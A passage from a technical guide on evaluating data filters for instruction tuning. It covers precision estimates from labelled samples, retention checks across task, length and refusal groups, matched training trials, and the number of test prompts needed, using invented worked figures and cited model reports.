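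The next step is to measure how often each filter is right. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this step for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Volunteers labelled a representative subset of the data, and the developers used the labels to compare and calibrate classifiers before running one on the whole dataset.

The people who label the pairs shouldn't see the filter's scores. They should record false responses, mismatches and vague instructions separately. Two people should label some of the same pairs, and if they often disagree, they need a clearer definition of a good pair.

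Suppose a pool has 100,000 pairs after cleaning and a score-based filter keeps 10,000. All the figures in this example are invented. A random sample of 400 pairs would include only about 40 that the filter kept, too few for a good estimate of precision. It is better to label 200 kept pairs and 200 discarded ones:

| | Pairs in pool | Labelled | Good | Estimated good pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 10,000 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 8,500 |
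| Discarded | 90,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 54,000 |

The filter's precision is 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. This is clearly better than random selection, which would have a precision of 62.5% because the pool contains about 62,500 good pairs. The filter's recall is only 13.6% (8,500 / 62,500), mainly because it keeps 10,000 pairs, which limits recall to 16%. Random selection would have a recall of 10%.

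Labelling the pairs that only one of two filters keeps is an efficient way to compare them. If a score-based filter and a mutual filter each keep 10,000 pairs and have 3,000 in common, the shared pairs don't affect which filter is more precise. Labelling 200 pairs from each of the two remaining groups of 7,000 therefore gives a sharper comparison than labelling 200 from each full set. If these labels are used to choose a filter or a cut-off, the final precision should be estimated from a fresh sample.

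NVIDIA used a quicker method to test a filter that resembles a mutual-consistency check. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it translated safety examples from English into six languages, translated them back, and dropped those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. This removed about 10–15% of the examples in each language. People then inspected the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to confirm that the filter was removing clear failures. Such an inspection catches a filter that doesn't work at all, but it should also include some pairs near the cut-off, where the borderline cases lie.

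### Check what the filter keeps

In the invented example, the average rating rises from 3.4 in the pool to 4.6 in the filtered set, but retention rates are uneven across groups, which is a problem. A filter that kept 10% of the pool and treated all groups alike would keep about 10% of each.

| Group | In pool | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | | | |
| Questions and explanations | 44,000 | 4,820 | 11.0% |
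| Writing | 20,000 | 2,800 | 14.0% |
| Coding | 15,000 | 1,350 | 9.0% |
| Classification and extraction | 21,000 | 1,030 | 4.9% |
| **Response length** | | | |
| Under 50 tokens | 30,000 | 900 | 3.0% |
| 50 to 300 tokens | 45,000 | 4,950 | 11.0% |
| Over 300 tokens | 25,000 | 4,150 | 16.6% |
| **Refusals** | | | |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
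| All other responses | 97,000 | 9,985 | 10.3% |

The filter has removed almost every refusal of a harmful request. You can't see this in the task rows because most refusals fall under questions and explanations, where the overall keep rate is fine. Length explains only part of the loss. If all 3,000 refusals are under 50 tokens, the filter kept 885 of the other 27,000 short responses. That is 3.3%, more than six times the keep rate for refusals.

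A low keep rate in a small group may be due to chance. Keeping 2 pairs out of 50 when 5 are expected isn't alarming, but keeping 10 out of 2,000 when 200 are expected can't be chance. A low rate can also be desirable, as when the filter removes refusals of harmless requests or shrinks a type of task in which most responses are wrong.

In this example, the developers could replace the single cut-off with a 10% cut within each length range and draw 200 refusals of harmful requests at random. After its translation check, NVIDIA similarly sampled the remaining examples so that each of the six languages had about 15,000.

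Some developers change the length distribution on purpose. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA removed all reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens to focus on problems with many steps. The same rule would delete nearly all of an ordinary instruction dataset.

### Train on three datasets

The trial should compare training on the filtered set, on random subsets of the same size and on the full pool. The runs on the filtered and random sets should use the same settings and number of training steps. The full-pool run should have its own sensible schedule, since it represents what the developers would do without a filter.

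Each set needs several training runs with different seeds, and each run on randomly selected data should use a new draw. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs on random data, drawing a new sample each time, but trained only once on each filtered set. Equal numbers of runs would be better, because a single run on filtered data may score well by chance.

Diddee and Ippolito redrew random subsets that shared more than 30% of their pairs with a filtered set, except on their smallest dataset. This is better avoided in a trial, because leaving out pairs that the filter selected can weaken the random baseline. If the filtered responses are twice as long as average, a random set with twice as many pairs is also worth adding, because it has about the same number of tokens as the filtered set.

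Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) give a good model for such a trial in *OpenThoughts*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for maths, coding and science, changing one step of their pipeline at a time. For each version, they produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used eight tests to choose between versions and held back four others until the experiments were over. This protects against picking a filter that happened to do well on one set of prompts.

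In one study, none of the methods for filtering answers gave a significant improvement, though choosing questions by difficulty or response length worked better than standard filters for pretraining data. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers reasoning about images, a difficulty filter and a filter for very short examples both lowered performance. The developers attributed the drop to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples. Training without a filter is therefore a serious option.

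One test or one data pool is not enough to decide whether to keep a filter. *FineInstructions* compares models pretrained on synthetic pairs with and without filtering by a judge model. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on filtered pairs won 46.5% of head-to-head comparisons when the pairs came from a corpus of 23 billion tokens, and 61.4% when they came from one of 300 billion. On the larger corpus, accuracy on a standard knowledge test barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.0.

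### How many test prompts are needed

Before training, the developers should decide what gain would justify the filter, then check that their tests can detect it. Suppose two models answer the same $N$ prompts and their outcomes differ on a share $d$ of them, so that one passes and the other fails. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between their success rates, they need about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

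The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means a real difference of this size gives a significant result in 80% of trials. For a 2-point difference and 20% disagreement, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 prompts.

If the models answer different prompts, each success or failure has a variance of 0.25 when the success rate is near 50%. The sum of the two variances, 0.5, replaces $d$, so each model needs about 9,800 prompts.

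| Difference to detect | Same prompts, 10% disagreement | Same prompts, 20% | Same prompts, 40% | Different prompts, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 31,400 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 9,800 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,700 | 3,500 | 4,400 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 1,300 | 1,600 |

A small pilot can measure the disagreement. If a judge gives probabilities instead of wins and losses, the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences replaces $d$. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that it typically required less than half as many prompts as the formula for separate sets.

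Kotawala also warns that users may mistakenly multiply the result of a standard calculator by 1 minus the correlation between the models, when several of these calculators return the number of prompts per group for an unpaired test. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 prompts instead of the correct 1,028.

The common tests are too small to detect differences of 2 points. If two models' results differ on 20% of prompts, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 4.4 points on AlpacaEval (805 prompts), 5.4 on IFEval (541 prompts) and 8.9 on a test with 200 prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same calculation for tests of video models and concludes that finding no significant difference on 200 questions establishes very little.

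Adding prompts helps less if they are near-copies of one another. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, the test couldn't reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. When Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions into subjects, that rose to six pairs.

More prompts also don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose a new seed typically shifts a model's true win rate by 1 point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 1.4 points from training alone. With 3,900 prompts and 20% disagreement, the prompts contribute a standard error of 0.7 points, and the two combine to about 1.6. Five runs per dataset reduce the combined error to about 1 point, which is still too large to detect a 2-point gain 80% of the time. So 3,900 prompts is a minimum for comparing two particular models, and a claim about the filter itself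 needs more.

The same model can score differently each time it is tested. The Olmo developers measured an average standard deviation over three runs of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces this noise.

For the final comparison, *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in 12 languages, recommends training with several seeds and using a paired bootstrap to check any claimed gain of a few points. The bootstrap repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement and recalculates the difference between the models on them. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling the training runs as well makes the interval account for variation between seeds, though with three or five runs it will be rough.

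### Compare the results and look for causes

Suppose the developers in the invented example train five times on each dataset and test with 3,900 prompts. The last column is for the filter with separate length ranges and restored refusals.

| Test | Full pool | Random 10,000 | Original filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, corrected for length | 51.4 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
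| Short factual questions answered correctly | 68% | 66% | 59% | 66% |
| Harmful requests refused | 94% | 92% | 71% | 92% |

The original filter would have looked better in a trial with only the chat test. The adjusted filter beats random selection by 2.4 points on that test, with a standard error of about 1, so the scores it assigns are probably useful. It beats the full pool by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The adjusted filter is worth keeping if the developers will train many models and want to save compute. If they plan to train once and have enough compute for the full pool, they have no good reason to use the filter.

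When a result is disappointing or odd, the pattern often suggests a cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered set beats the full pool but not the random subset | The gain comes from training on fewer pairs | The full pool with fewer training steps |
| The filtered set beats the random subset but not the full pool | The scores work, but the cut is too strict | A larger filtered set |
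| The win rate rises, but not after correction for length | The filter selects long responses | A random set with as many tokens |
| One test collapses and the others improve | A type of task or answer format is missing | Retention rates by task and length |
| Precision is high, but training doesn't improve | The pool was already clean, or the kept pairs are too similar | Precision of a random sample; near-duplicates |
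| A mutual filter's best pairs are stock phrases or copied text | The responses are easy to predict without the instruction | The loss with and without the instruction |
| The model complies with more harmful requests | Refusals are missing, or harmful pairs make up a larger share | Retention rates for both; a separate safety test |
| The order of the datasets changes with the seed | The difference is smaller than the noise | More runs before any other change |

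### When to repair a pair

Discarding a pair wastes a good instruction if only the response is faulty. Repairing the response makes sense when the instruction is worth keeping, the fault is easy to identify, and someone can check the new response. The boiling-point pair needs one corrected number. The wine pair needs a new answer about removing stains. The pair with the instruction "Make it better" isn't worth repairing, because nobody can tell what a good response would be.

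The Olmo developers tried to repair cut-off responses before discarding any. In a collection of maths problems, some solutions had been cut off at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The developers had the original model solve those problems again with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and dropped only the examples that were still incomplete. Discarding every cut-off solution at the start would have removed mainly the problems with the longest solutions.

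Repairing a response can also make it match its instruction again. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that after training data was translated, responses often no longer had the format their instructions asked for. In early tests, models trained on this data followed instructions less well. NVIDIA had a small model correct the format of the responses, but discarded very short translation examples, which had made earlier models worse.

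If most of the responses are mediocre, it may be simpler to replace them all. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA kept its maths and science problems and had a different model write new solutions. Rewriting tended to help more than filtering in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

Repair requires at least one new response per pair, and it makes the data sound more like the model that rewrites it. The repaired pairs therefore need another round of checks for accuracy, duplicates and test questions. A trial that combines filtering with repair should also include a random subset repaired in the same way. If that subset produces an equally good model, the gain came from the repair and the filter is unnecessary.
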